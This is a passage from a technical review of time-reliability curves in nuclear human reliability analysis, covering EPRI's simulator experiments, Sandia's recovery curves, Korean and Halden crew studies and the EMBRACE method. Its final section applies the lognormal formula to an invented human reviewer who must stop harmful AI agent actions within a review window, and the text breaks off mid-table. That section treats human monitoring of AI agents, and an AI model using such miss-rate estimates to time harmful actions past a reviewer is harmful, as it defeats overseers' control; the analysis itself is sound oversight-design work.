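Mafu also objects to how the model treats lateness itself. The model gives the same curve to a crew that never notices the cue and a crew that notices it but thinks slowly, though the two failures may depend on time differently. Slow thinkers will mostly finish if they have more time, but people who have overlooked an alarm may keep overlooking it until something else draws their attention.

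In Mafu's view, the model also offers little help in improving reliability, because its output does not show how to reach a required level. An analyst can estimate the effect of better training or displays by changing K1 or K3, but these factors are too coarse to show which display to change.

The model stayed in use despite these objections. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2008), a compendium from India's nuclear regulator, AERB, includes HCR among its methods and prints the correlation in an appendix. In its 2006 evaluation, the NRC assessed HCR only in combination with the results of EPRI's operator reliability experiments, the larger programme that had tested the three-curve hypothesis.

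## Experiments with licensed crews: EPRI's operator reliability programme

EPRI's operator reliability experiments timed licensed crews in simulated accidents, mainly to test the three curves of the human cognitive reliability model. The curves were partly right. EPRI kept the idea of measuring time in multiples of the median, but it replaced the Weibull curves with lognormal ones and sorted responses by type of cue instead of type of thinking. It also paired the new correlation with a second method that hardly uses time.

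### A test of an existing model

Reviews disagree about whether the model or the data came first. Boring and colleagues write both that the model is built on data from the experiments and that EPRI ran the experiments to test and improve the model. The dates support the second version. Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic proposed the model in 1984, and Weston and colleagues described its three curves as an existing method in June 1987. Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988), in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, reported that the model's basic hypotheses were "partially valid" and that more work was needed. Moieni and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiments, also mention a need to check the model's validity during the project.

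The name of the new correlation probably caused the confusion. EPRI called it HCR/ORE, after the older human cognitive reliability model and the later operator reliability experiments, although it does not use the model's 1984 Weibull curves.

### Plants, crews and timings

Boring and colleagues, citing the programme's appendices, report that it covered eight plants. Four had pressurized water reactors, in which hot water from the reactor makes steam in separate steam generators, and four had boiling water reactors, in which the water boils in the reactor vessel. The programme's researchers watched several crews at each plant. They used 14 different scenarios for pressurized water reactors and 16 for boiling water reactors, and ran some of them at more than one plant.

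In the approach that Moieni and colleagues describe, the simulator logs when each malfunction begins, when each alarm sounds and when the operators act, along with readings such as temperature and pressure. Observers note whether the actions are correct and complete, and the crew explains afterwards what it had trouble with. The analyst then orders the crews by response time and plots the share that has yet to respond against time, as in the table of ten invented crews.

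Doing this by hand took so much work that EPRI later automated it with a program called OPERAS, which ran on a personal computer connected to the simulator. A sample record from June 1990 lists the emergency procedures one crew used. It also marks a problem at a numbered step in two of them, which response times alone would not show.

### Five kinds of cue

The experiments concentrated on what crews do after an accident has begun, when written procedures tell them how to respond. EPRI sorted these responses by how the cue and the response relate in time:

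| Type | What prompts the response | Example | In the correlation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP1 | An alarm or reading shows that the plant's state has changed | Dealing with a pressurizer spray that has started by itself | Yes |
| CP2 | After a first cue, the crew waits until a reading passes a set value | Starting heat removal once the water pool that absorbs the reactor's steam passes 95°F | Yes |
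| CP3 | After a first cue, the crew must act before a reading reaches a critical value | Injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid before the same pool reaches 110°F | Yes |
| CP4 | The crew finishes the previous step of a procedure | Blocking automatic depressurization before lowering the water level | No |
| CP5 | The crew must keep a reading within limits | Holding the water level in a steam generator steady | No |

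Response time is hard to define for CP4 and CP5, because a step in the middle of a procedure has no alarm of its own, and holding a level steady is continuous work with no single moment of response.

With this classification, analysts don't have to make the older model's hard choice between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, because the procedure usually makes clear whether, for example, a crew has to wait for a temperature to reach 95°F. But all five types assume that a procedure exists, so the experiments provide little evidence about crews that have to reason their way through an accident that no procedure fits.

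### The lognormal correlation

The correlation is the lognormal formula that also fits the early part of Swain's curve. With t, m and sigma as before, the probability of a late response is

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / sigma).

In this formula, as in the 1984 model, the probability depends only on the ratio of available time to median time, and an analyst still needs a median for each new task. The three types of thinking (skill, rule and knowledge) no longer determine the curve, and a lognormal distribution has replaced the Weibull, which had a fixed minimum time. However, Kohlhepp lists the choice between the three types among thirteen areas in which users of EPRI's software must exercise judgement.

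Boring and colleagues reproduce the average sigma for each type of cue, with bounds at the 5th and 95th percentiles:

| Reactor type | Cue type | Average sigma | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water | CP1 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Pressurized water | CP2 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Pressurized water | CP3 | 0.77 | too few data | too few data |
| Boiling water | CP1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
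| Boiling water | CP2 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Boiling water | CP3 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

CP2 has the smallest sigma for both reactor types, probably because the plant sets much of the timing. If every crew has to wait ten minutes for the pool to warm up and then takes one to four minutes to act, the total times range only from 11 to 14 minutes. CP3, where the crew chooses when to act, has the largest sigma. Some crews will act at the first cue, and others will wait as the reading climbs towards the limit.

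To work an example, suppose that a crew has twice the median time. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. For CP1 in a pressurized water reactor, 0.693/0.57 is 1.22, and the normal distribution leaves 0.11 above that value. The same steps give 0.03 for CP2 and 0.18 for CP3. With more time the three types draw apart:

| Time available, in medians | CP1 (sigma 0.57) | CP2 (sigma 0.38) | CP3 (sigma 0.77) |
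|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0019 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.00001 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0014 |

Two of these columns are nearly the same as curves from the older model. At two, three and five times the median response time, the rule-based Weibull gave 0.12, 0.031 and 0.0025, close to the values for CP1, and the knowledge-based one gave 0.19, 0.081 and 0.018, close to those for CP3. So changing the formula mattered less than changing which tasks get which curve. The procedures cover CP3 responses and crews practise them, yet their times spread as widely as the older model predicted for crews reasoning from first principles. A wide spread can come from freedom over when to act as well as from difficulty.

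The formulas differ greatly for short times. The older model gives no chance of success in less than half the median time, while the lognormal with a sigma of 0.57 has 11 per cent of crews responding by then. The lognormal is more plausible, since some crews are quick.

### Medians from seconds to half an hour

The correlation also needs a median for each task. Those below are averages across the plants or scenarios in which EPRI timed the task, and the range covers the individual medians:

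| Task | Average median | Range of medians |
|---|---|---|
| *Pressurized water reactors* | | |
| Shut the reactor down by hand after the automatic shutdown fails | 16 s | 12–23 s |
| Diagnose a safety valve stuck open, check the emergency injection and stop the main coolant pumps | 271 s | 135–373 s |
| Try to restore feedwater after losing it completely | 365 s | 300–431 s |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator | 500 s | 220–1,021 s |
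| Begin a natural cooldown after losing cooling to plant components | 566 s | 428–704 s |
| *Boiling water reactors* | | |
| Try to restart the steam-driven cooling pumps in a blackout | 84 s | 30–132 s |
| Inject neutron-absorbing liquid after the automatic shutdown fails | 134 s | 65–222 s |
| Depressurize and start low-pressure cooling after a feedwater pipe breaks | 758 s | 590–926 s |
| Depressurize and connect other water supplies in a blackout | 1,190 s | 1,074–1,248 s |

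At least one published entry contains an error. For starting to cool the steam-absorbing pool after a failed shutdown, the average median is 223 seconds, which is outside the stated range of 47 to 145 seconds.

The ranges show how risky it is to borrow a median from another plant. If a crew has 20 minutes to isolate a ruptured steam generator and sigma is 0.57, the probability of a late response is 0.06 with the average median of 500 seconds, 0.0015 with the fastest median and 0.39 with the slowest. The analyst cannot tell from the type of accident alone which median applies, so EPRI's approach calls for a median from the plant's own simulator or, failing that, from its operators and trainers.

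The trainers' estimates can also be unreliable, because people often judge poorly how long a complicated response takes. One way around this is to ask at what reading, such as a water level, they would act, and then use a computer model of the plant to convert that reading into a time.

### How far the data reach

Risk analysts usually need the part of the curve that the experiments could not observe. The slowest of 15 crews represents a probability of about one in 15, which the CP1 curve reaches at 2.4 times the median response time. The curve reaches one in 1,000 at 5.8 times the median, and its values between those two points are extrapolated.

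Pooling many tasks extends the reach of the data somewhat, but only if the tasks share a sigma, and the bounds in the table suggest that they often do not. For CP1 in a pressurized water reactor, sigma may be as low as 0.26 or as high as 0.88. At twice the median time, those bounds give non-response probabilities of 0.004 and 0.22. At five times the median, they give 0.0000000003 and 0.034, which differ by a factor of about 100 million.

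Using the average sigma also tends to understate the risk. If sigma were equally likely to be 0.26, 0.57 or 0.88, the average probability that a crew had not responded by five times the median time would be 0.012, which is five times the 0.0024 given by the average sigma of 0.57. Nearly all of that risk comes from the tasks with the largest sigma.

A more basic problem is that the fitted data exclude crews that misdiagnosed the event, so the lognormal curve falls towards zero, whereas the real probability of failure should level off.

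Moieni and colleagues describe a failure that more time would not have prevented. At one pressurized water reactor, the procedure for restoring main feedwater contained an error, and 14 or 15 crews in simulator sessions could not restore the feedwater. The utility corrected the procedure and went through its logic with the staff. Before then, a lognormal curve would have predicted success for almost any crew given enough time, even though the crews all failed for the same reason, which lay outside the control room.

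### Why EPRI added the cause-based decision trees

EPRI published the correlation in its 1992 guide, *An Approach to the Analysis of Operator Actions in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, along with a companion method for such cases, the cause-based decision trees. These are the eight yes-or-no trees mentioned earlier. In *Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis*, Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter (2016) call them supplementary to the correlation and note that EPRI's software contains both.

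Four of the trees cover what the crew learns from the plant, and four cover what it does with the procedure. Each ends in a set of probabilities:

| What goes wrong | Some of the questions the analyst answers | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| The information is not available | Is there an indicator in the control room, and is it accurate? | 0.5 |
| Nobody attends to it | Is workload high? Is there an alarm? | 0.03 |
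| Someone misreads or miscommunicates it | Is the indicator easy to find and read? | 0.007 |
| It is misleading | Does the procedure warn of this? Have the crews trained for it? | 1.0 |
| The crew skips a step | Does the step stand alone? Do crews tick off steps? | 0.1 |
| The crew misunderstands an instruction | Is the wording standard and complete? | 0.06 |
| The crew misreads the procedure's logic | Does the step combine "not", "and" and "or"? | 0.049 |
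| The crew deliberately departs from the procedure | Does it trust the instructions? | close to certain |

The analyst multiplies each probability by the chance that nobody corrects the error, and adds up the results. Time affects the total mainly by changing the chance of correction. A technical adviser arrives 10 to 15 minutes after the reactor shuts down, an emergency support centre may be working after an hour, and a new shift takes a fresh look after six to nine hours, depending on shift length. An analyst normally counts only one of these as a chance to correct the error.

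If a busy crew has to watch a front-panel gauge with no alarm, one decision tree gives an error probability of 0.015. If the crew also does not tick off steps in an otherwise clear procedure, another tree adds 0.003. The total is 0.018, provided the other six trees give negligible values and nobody corrects the errors. For a CP1 response, the correlation gives 0.027 when the time available is three times the median response time and 0.0024 when it is five times the median. Good practice is to calculate both the tree total and the correlation value and use the higher, which is the correlation value up to about 3.3 times the median and the tree total beyond that.

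The two methods also lead to different remedies. In the trees, adding an alarm to the gauge cuts the gauge's contribution from 0.015 to 0.00075. In the correlation, an alarm helps only if it changes the median response time or starts the clock sooner. Most of the trees' probabilities come from THERP's tables, with some changes after the simulator experiments. None are measurements of these crews, so the floor they put under the curve rests largely on older estimates.

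### Sandia's curves for recovery actions

Sandia researchers tried a different way of grouping responses at the simulator for LaSalle, a boiling water reactor plant. Weston and colleagues first asked operators and instructors to rate how hard it was to recognise and evaluate the problem in each of nine training drills, hoping that drills with the same ratings could share a curve. But scores from people who had just finished the same drill often spanned nearly the whole scale. The ratings for recognition matched the measured times only weakly, and those for evaluation did not match them at all.

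This result also counts against the older practice of sorting tasks by judged difficulty. If people who have just been through an event cannot agree on how hard it was, a risk analyst who has only read about it is unlikely to do better.

In the second phase, 12 crews faced eight severe accidents taken from the plant's risk study. The researchers grouped actions that were operationally similar, such as those that restore the plant's own safety-related power supply, and tested whether the response times within each group differed significantly. They then fitted a lognormal curve to each of ten groups. They published the spreads in base-10 logarithms, which the last column below converts for comparison with EPRI's sigmas:

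| Recovery action | Number of timings | Median (minutes) | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the automatic shutdown by hand | 82 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Restore the plant's own safety-related power supply | 30 | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| Operate a system by hand before it starts automatically | 63 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| Override an automatic system that would do harm | 24 | 3.8 | 1.20 |
| Switch to low-pressure cooling when high-pressure systems fail | 10 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
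| Restore non-safety power supplied from outside the plant | 24 | 11.2 | 1.01 |

Most of these sigmas are larger than EPRI's, partly because Sandia pooled the raw times of several tasks, and any difference between the tasks' medians widens the spread. EPRI divided each response time by the median for its own task before comparing tasks. The statistical tests were meant to prevent unlike tasks from being pooled, but with a dozen crews a test can easily miss a real difference.

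With a sigma of 1.0, about 5 per cent of crews still have not responded after five times the median time, more than 20 times the share for EPRI's CP1. The low-pressure cooling group's sigma of 0.28 errs the other way, implying that only about one crew in 30,000 would need more than three times the median, or 27 minutes. That estimate rests on ten timings, and Weston and colleagues asked for more data on the group.

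The times varied most for the decision to cool the core with dirty water from systems such as the fire pumps, which is a last resort. The median time to ask for this was 1.4 minutes, but sigma was 2.33, so the fitted curve implies that about one crew in 18 would wait more than an hour. This curve is also based on few timings, and the hour is an extrapolation. Still, long delays are plausible, because crews may have been reluctant to give an order that contaminates the reactor.

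In an example that Weston and colleagues use to show how the curves are applied, a valve has failed to open automatically and the core will be damaged in 70 minutes. Reaching and opening the valve by hand takes up to 15 minutes, which leaves 55 for diagnosis. The curve for systems that fail to start, with a median of 2.3 minutes and a converted sigma of 1.06, gives a probability of late diagnosis of about 0.0013. Swain's curve gives about a tenth of that at 55 minutes. The Sandia median and spread come from measurements, but there were at most a few dozen timings, so a probability this small is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

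The method is also slightly pessimistic, because it sets separate limits for diagnosis and action. A crew that diagnosed the fault after 56 minutes and opened the valve in 13 would save the core, but the calculation counts it as a failure. Weston and colleagues left it to further research to determine whether different analysts would put the same action in the same group.

### From the simulator to the plant

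Dolby's doubt about whether simulator timings hold in a real plant, where crews are not expecting an accident, applies to all these experiments. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was working on this problem for the NRC by 1979, when it reviewed the existing data on operator response. It reported its first exercises on a pressurized water reactor simulator in 1981, three years before the human cognitive reliability model appeared. It aimed to set criteria for safety-related operator actions, including how soon a plant's designers may count on a person to act.

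Oak Ridge's experiments and related studies collected data on operator performance from both full-scope simulators and plant records of real events, so the researchers could compare simulator times with times in the field. Neither EPRI's sigmas nor Sandia's curves include such a comparison. Plant records are an imperfect check because real upsets are mostly milder than the accidents in a risk study, and they don't put a dozen crews through the same event, as a simulator study can. Agreement on common upsets would therefore support the simulator's medians much better than its tails.

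The question was still open in 1987, when Weston and colleagues recommended analysing how conditions and operators' responses might differ between a simulator and an actual accident, and correcting for the differences where necessary and possible. The utilities that adopted OPERAS worked on part of it. According to Moieni and colleagues, Northeast Utilities saw the program's most immediate use as checking the simulator's behaviour against real plant upsets and detailed computer models. Such a check can confirm that the simulated pressure falls as fast as the real one would, but not how soon operators in the plant would notice.

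## Later simulator records: does the time available predict failure?

Researchers can check whether the curves predict what crews do in the simulator, though it is hard to check whether simulator times hold in a real plant. Korean, Norwegian and American groups have recorded licensed crews in simulated accidents with known time limits. If the time available alone predicted failure well, as Swain's curve assumes, crews would rarely fail tasks with long limits, and tasks with the same limit would have similar failure rates.

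### Eighteen tasks with known limits

In *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs* (2018), Kim, Lee and colleagues at South Korea's nuclear safety regulator pooled records of 18 tasks. They wanted to see whether Swain's curve suits main control rooms (MCRs) with computer screens in place of gauges and alarm tiles. Seven tasks come from nine Korean crews, who faced a pipe break, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of electrical power. The other eleven come from 14 crews at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway, who faced tube ruptures and losses of feedwater, each in a plain and a complicated version.

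A crew failed a task if it did not reach the correct decision within the time available, so the counts include both late responses and wrong judgements. Grouping the 18 tasks by time limit gives:

| Minutes available | Tasks | Attempts | Failures | Share that failed | Swain's median, averaged over the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 50% | 25% |
| 12–25 | 5 | 63 | 9 | 14% | 2% |
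| 32–40 | 4 | 48 | 10 | 21% | 0.06% |
| 50–720 | 7 | 53 | 12 | 23% | 0.01% |

The last column interpolates between the values in Swain's table. For the 101 attempts with more than half an hour available, his medians add up to about 0.04 expected failures, but the crews failed 22 times.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the curve. The Halden researchers made some accidents complicated on purpose, so the failure rates are higher than a plant should expect, and a task with a long limit may also be a harder task. A crew given more time for the same task would surely do no worse. But Swain's curve makes a stronger claim, because it gives one probability for all tasks with the same limit, apart from the choice between median and bounds. Three pairs of tasks test that claim directly:

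| Minutes available | Failures on one task | Failures on another | Swain's median | Median after the Korean update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 of 7 crews | 0 of 7 | 0.25 | 0.099 |
| 32 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

Nine crews had 100 minutes and all failed because no procedure covered the task. They also had no indicator and no training for it. In the four-minute task that every crew failed, an indicator was faulty and the crews had never seen the situation before. The study's text gives the failures as 14 out of 14 crews, but its table gives seven out of seven. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011), which covers the Halden tube ruptures in detail, lists a pair of tasks that differ in whether a relief valve's indicator reads closed or open. The two four-minute tasks are probably that pair.

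The counts may understate how often crews fail. One Korean crew entered the wrong procedure, and its session ended after 30 minutes, before it could attempt three tasks with longer limits. Kim and colleagues left that crew out of the figures for those tasks, although a diagnosis probability should cover errors such as entering the wrong procedure.

### Why the updated curve stays low

Kim and colleagues then used the records to revise Swain's curve by Bayesian inference, which combines an earlier estimate (the prior) with new data according to how strongly each supports a given value. Their prior at each time limit was Swain's lognormal distribution, with his median and bounds. The data were the number of crews that failed out of the number that tried. When no crew failed a task, they used the failure rate that would give a 50% chance of no failures, which is 0.094 for seven crews.

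Swain's nominal curve describes ordinary conditions, so the researchers also had to remove the effect of bad conditions. They rated each task on nine performance shaping factors, such as training, stress and teamwork, and compared tasks whose ratings differed in only one or a few respects. For example, if two tasks differ only in training, and crews fail the one with poor training at a rate of 0.02 and the other at 0.01, poor training gets a weight of 2.

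After these steps, the updated median at 100 minutes is 0.000068, both for the task that every crew failed and for the one that no crew failed. Swain's own curve gives almost the same figure at that time. Updating on the raw count of nine failures in nine attempts would have given a median of about 0.9, because that result is practically impossible at Swain's rate and would overwhelm the prior. The adjustment for conditions must therefore have removed nearly all of the failures' effect. The successes could hardly move the estimate, since seven crews in a row will almost always succeed whether the true failure rate is one in 100 or one in 14,000.

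A nominal curve can leave out bad conditions if the analyst can add their effect back for real tasks that have them. The published weights are too small to do this. For a 32-minute limit, the updated median failure probability is 0.00068. Multiplying it by all four weights given for limits of 20 to 40 minutes raises it only to about 0.045, but seven crews in ten failed one of the tasks with a 32-minute limit.

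Kim and colleagues conclude that the updated probabilities are similar to Swain's. For limits above half an hour, the two are similar mostly because the update left the prior unchanged. Kim and colleagues also say that they have too few data for accurate values and that it is premature to call the weights reasonable.

One of those weights is still informative because it measures the effect of time in these records. Moving from a limit of at most 20 minutes to one of 20 to 40 minutes changed the failure probability by a factor of 2.67, and moving to more than 40 minutes changed it by a factor of only 1.30. By comparison, Swain's median falls about 26-fold between 20 and 40 minutes alone. For limits of 20 to 40 minutes, the difference between normal and poor teamwork had a weight of 3.20, larger than the weight for extra time.

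### A Korean curve from 125 diagnosis times

Analysts used Swain's method in the risk assessment of Shinkori 3, the first plant of Korea's APR1400 design. The plant has a fully digital control room, and it was unclear whether a US curve from the days of analogue panels was valid there. To check, Jung and Lee (2019) built a curve from measured times in *Simulator-based Time Reliability Curve for HRA of Digitalized Main Control Room*. They timed 12 crews across 18 abnormal and emergency events during regular training at a plant with a digital control room, which gave 125 diagnosis times.

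The method needs no assumption about the shape of the curve. The analyst sorts the n times from shortest to longest and gives the i-th time a probability of late response of

P(T > tᵢ) = 1 − i/(n + 1).

With 125 times, the longest gets 1/126, or about 0.008, and the data say nothing about lower probabilities.

The new curve lies between Swain's median and his upper bound from 1 to 10 minutes, and close to the median after that. This supports Swain's experts over a limited range. His median reaches 0.01 at 20 minutes, which is near the lowest probability that 125 recorded times can show, so the data cannot confirm his values at half an hour or more.

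The agreement also hides a large difference between two kinds of event. The 69 times from abnormal events had a mean of 4.6 minutes and a standard deviation of 2.8, while the 56 from emergencies had a mean of 9.1 and a standard deviation of 2.9. Jung and Lee attribute the small spread relative to the mean in emergencies to the formal procedures that crews follow once the reactor has shut down. Lognormal distributions with these means and standard deviations have medians of about 3.9 and 8.7 minutes, and sigmas of about 0.56 and 0.31. Under these distributions, the probability of a late response with 10 minutes available is about 0.05 for an abnormal event and 0.32 for an emergency, compared with 0.1 on Swain's curve. A sample with more emergencies would have produced a different pooled curve.

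Other simulator studies support this. *Some Empirical Insights on Diagnostic Performance of the Operating Crew* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2011) found that crews with computerised procedures were somewhat faster than crews with paper ones when the accident had an obvious symptom, but that diagnosis time depended heavily on the event. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024) describes experiments by Japanese utilities and reactor makers in which time-reliability correlations varied with the accident and the type of crew. Jung and colleagues (2024) proposed a new correlation for plants with modern displays and controls.

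### More wrong diagnoses than late ones

A curve made from diagnosis times can only show how late diagnoses were. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, also counted errors, using 105 simulator records from 12 crews at a digital plant. After a reactor shuts down, these crews follow one procedure to check the plant's safety functions and then a flowchart to identify the type of accident. Jung treated the two procedures together as the diagnosis.

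He recorded 15 unsafe acts, his term for errors during this process. Eleven were misdiagnoses and four were late diagnoses. The table lists the accidents in order of mean diagnosis time, from 10.4 minutes for excessive steam demand to 5.3 minutes for a loss of all feedwater:

| Accident | Records | Misdiagnoses | Late diagnoses | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive steam demand | 4 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
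| Loss of coolant | 49 | 6 | 2 | 16% |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 31 | 3 | 1 | 13% |
| Loss of all AC power | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Loss of all feedwater | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These sessions had time limits, but even if every late crew had finished correctly with more time, the share of records with an error would have dropped only from 14 to 10 per cent.

The accidents that took longest to diagnose also had the highest error rates. Jung attributes both to complexity, since the researchers had added extra malfunctions to some of the scenarios in the top three rows. The time crews take may therefore be a useful sign of how hard a task is, but that does not mean the time they are allowed predicts whether they fail. The pattern rests on five accidents, one of which has only four records.

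An unsafe act is not the same as a failure. Instructors stepped in when a crew passed the time limit, so nobody knows how much longer the late crews would have needed, or whether the crews that misdiagnosed the accident would have corrected themselves. Some misdiagnoses were also less serious than others. A crew that wrongly concluded that several accidents were happening at once went to a general recovery procedure, which is also meant for cases where the diagnosis fails.

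Extra time probably corrects a wrong diagnosis only if someone questions it. In the 2011 Korean experiments, decision makers risked a wrong conclusion when they judged the plant's state from abnormal information without consulting the others. The regulator's study found that supervisors commonly assessed the situation alone. Its researchers coded what crews said aloud and heard them check readings, propose actions and check again, but rarely heard them discuss what was happening in the plant. The 2011 study also found that crews in computerised control rooms had a better chance of recovering from errors, because everyone could see the same information.

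### Analysts' predictions against crews' results

The international and US empirical studies tested the methods as analysts use them in practice. Teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail certain tasks, crews then performed the tasks in a simulator, and independent experts compared the predictions with the results. The international study used the Halden simulator and covered nine actions after a tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater. Because it supplied the Halden half of the 18 tasks above, it adds separate evidence about the methods but not about crews.

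Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, describe the later study at an American plant's training simulator. Nine teams applied the methods, and most methods had two teams. Unlike the international teams, these analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. Four crews of five operators gave results for four tasks:

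- All four crews failed a task after the loss of a cooling system and of the seal water for the main coolant pumps.
- Three of four failed one of the tasks in a loss of feedwater followed by a tube rupture.
- None of the four failed another task in that same accident.
- None of three failed a task in a plain tube rupture.

Most methods ranked the tasks by difficulty roughly correctly, including the two that rely on time-reliability curves, ASEP (the shortened version of Swain's method) and EPRI's combination of its correlation with the cause-based trees. Two teams using the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other. ASEP and the EPRI combination gave more consistent numbers than SPAR-H, which uses time only as one multiplier among several. These results support the curves, but many teams, across the methods, underestimated the hardest task.

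There were too few crews to test the predicted probabilities themselves. Liao and colleagues compared the predictions with uncertainty bounds calculated from an uninformative prior. By that calculation, no failures in four attempts is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.0005 to 0.36. The study therefore judged the methods mainly by whether the analysts had foreseen what would give the crews trouble.

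Liao and colleagues find that methods relying strongly on time-reliability curves, such as ASEP, are "poorly equipped" to deal with the difficulties in operators' thinking. Analysts also tended to consider only the initial diagnosis and left out the thinking a crew does while it works through a procedure. These gaps matter because Bye and colleagues name eight kinds of trouble that crews in the international study had with procedures, and none is a shortage of time. The eight include judging trends, instructions whose literal wording conflicts with their purpose, and following the text word for word.

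Even the time was open to dispute, because the analysts had to decide which procedure steps to count, how long each would take, and how much to allow for distractions. Liao and colleagues warn that when time is tight, small differences in the time window can produce large differences in the failure probability. Some analysts accepted the trainers' estimates without question, which could make the predictions worse. Dropping the curve does not remove this problem, because SPAR-H teams who disagreed about whether time was adequate also got widely different results.

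The two studies agreed on most of their general findings, and crews at the American plant performed much like crews at Halden.

### Where time limits matter

Defenders of the curves can reply that the methods were always meant for accidents in which the crew might run out of time, and that the records contain such cases. In the regulator's study, one crew worked slowly in good conditions and another spent time discussing something irrelevant. Both diagnosed the accident correctly, but too late. These two cases helped push the updated medians above Swain's for limits between 10 and 30 minutes, where his curve had underestimated how often crews would be late. The study's weights for time were also largest at the shortest limits.

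Another reply is that some apparent failures of the curves come from starting the clock at the wrong cue. In *Determining Cue Presentation Time for Diagnosis Error Probability of THERP-like Methods*, Kim and Kim propose using the spread of measured performance times to decide when the clock should start. A better cue would improve many estimates, but it could not fix the estimate for the 100-minute task, because the crews had no indicator for it.

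The Korean error counts allow a rough estimate of how much time must be available before misdiagnosis becomes a larger risk than lateness. The rate of misdiagnosis in Jung's 105 records was about 0.10. On the lognormal correlation, the probability of a late response is also 0.10 when the time available is about twice the median response time, using EPRI's average sigma of 0.57 for simple alarm responses, or about 1.5 times the median, using the sigma of 0.34 from later Korean work. With less time than that, lateness is the larger risk, and a time-reliability curve describes most of the risk of failure. With three times the median, the probability of a late response falls to 0.027 and 0.0006 respectively, and misdiagnosis accounts for most of the risk. The crossing point would change with the difficulty of the accidents, because Jung's sample mixes easy and complicated ones.

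This defence supports the correlations that express time in multiples of the median better than it supports Swain's curve, which does not account for how long a task normally takes.

### EMBRACE: time plus cognitive error

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has built a method that keeps a time-reliability curve for lateness and adds a separate estimate for mistakes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, describe it as

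P(failure) = P(late) + P(cognitive error).

Adding the two probabilities slightly overstates the total because a crew can be both mistaken and late, but the overlap is negligible when both are small. The lateness term uses the lognormal formula from EPRI's correlation, with a fixed sigma of 0.3403. It replaces the median response time with the time required for the whole task, from noticing the cue to carrying out the action. The researchers obtained the sigma from simulator records of the APR1400 design. It is close to the 0.31 implied by the earlier emergency times, but well below the 0.56 for abnormal events.

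For the cognitive error term, the analyst breaks the procedure into small steps, each belonging to one of 22 types, and takes an error probability for each type from the same database. The error probability is 0.00011 for checking an alarm, 0.00216 for diagnosing, and 0.00562 for moving to another procedure. The analyst multiplies these by weights for bad conditions, such as 5 for high stress, adds them up, and multiplies the sum by the chance that nobody in the crew catches the error.

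Suppose that a task requires 10 minutes, and its procedure has 20 alarm checks, two diagnosing steps and one move to another procedure. The step probabilities add up to 0.012, and high stress raises this to 0.061. If the crew catches nine errors in ten (an invented figure), 0.006 remains:

| Minutes available | Late | Cognitive error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.117 | 0.006 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
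| 30 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 60 | 0.00000007 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

EMBRACE's total hardly changes after half an hour, whereas Swain's median keeps falling, to 0.0001 at one hour. EMBRACE's minimum comes from errors that researchers counted in simulators, a better basis than the older tables used for most of EPRI's trees.

The method's single fixed sigma of 0.34 is risky if spreads vary between events as much as the institute's own earlier data suggest. With three times the required time available, a sigma of 0.57 would raise the lateness term more than fortyfold. The cognitive error term counts steps in a procedure, so it is hard to see how an analyst would apply it to the task that all nine crews failed, which had no procedure. The method's weight of 5 for poor procedures fits a flawed procedure better than a missing one.

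The 2026 assessment of EMBRACE examined the software that does the calculation. Five experts in usability and human factors reviewed its screens with the help of AI agents, which cut the review time by 43 per cent. They found inconsistent controls, unexplained abbreviations, weak protection against accidental actions and no check that the values analysts entered were valid. These faults matter because an analyst's slip can distort a risk estimate, just as a bad curve can, but the review did not test whether the probabilities are right. EMBRACE's figures come from simulators of one Korean plant design, so the most useful test would be to predict the failures of crews who did not contribute to its database, such as those at Halden.

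## Calculation: what the curves would charge for a review window

EMBRACE's lateness term and EPRI's correlation both need only a typical time for the task and a sigma, so anyone who supplies those two numbers can work out a miss rate for a person reviewing an AI agent's actions. The case below is invented, so its results show how the formulas behave, not how real reviewers perform. Boring and colleagues made similar guesses in early reactor simulations, where they drew the timing of operators' actions from lognormal distributions centred on 5, 15 or 45 minutes, depending on how complex they judged the action to be.

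### An invented reviewer

An agent's actions appear one at a time on a reviewer's screen. Each goes ahead after a fixed review window unless the reviewer presses a stop button. When an action is harmful, the reviewer takes a median of 60 seconds to press the button after the action appears. Sigma is 0.7, EPRI's average for boiling water reactor crews responding to an alarm. About two-thirds of the responses take between 30 and 121 seconds, and one in twenty takes longer than 190. For now, the calculation assumes that the reviewer never misjudges a harmful action and has nothing else waiting.

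The probability that a harmful action gets through is the lognormal formula with these values:

P(miss) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/60) / 0.7), with t in seconds.

The table sets it beside Swain's median, interpolated between the values in his table:

| Review window | Lognormal miss probability | Swain's median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.9995 | 1.0 |
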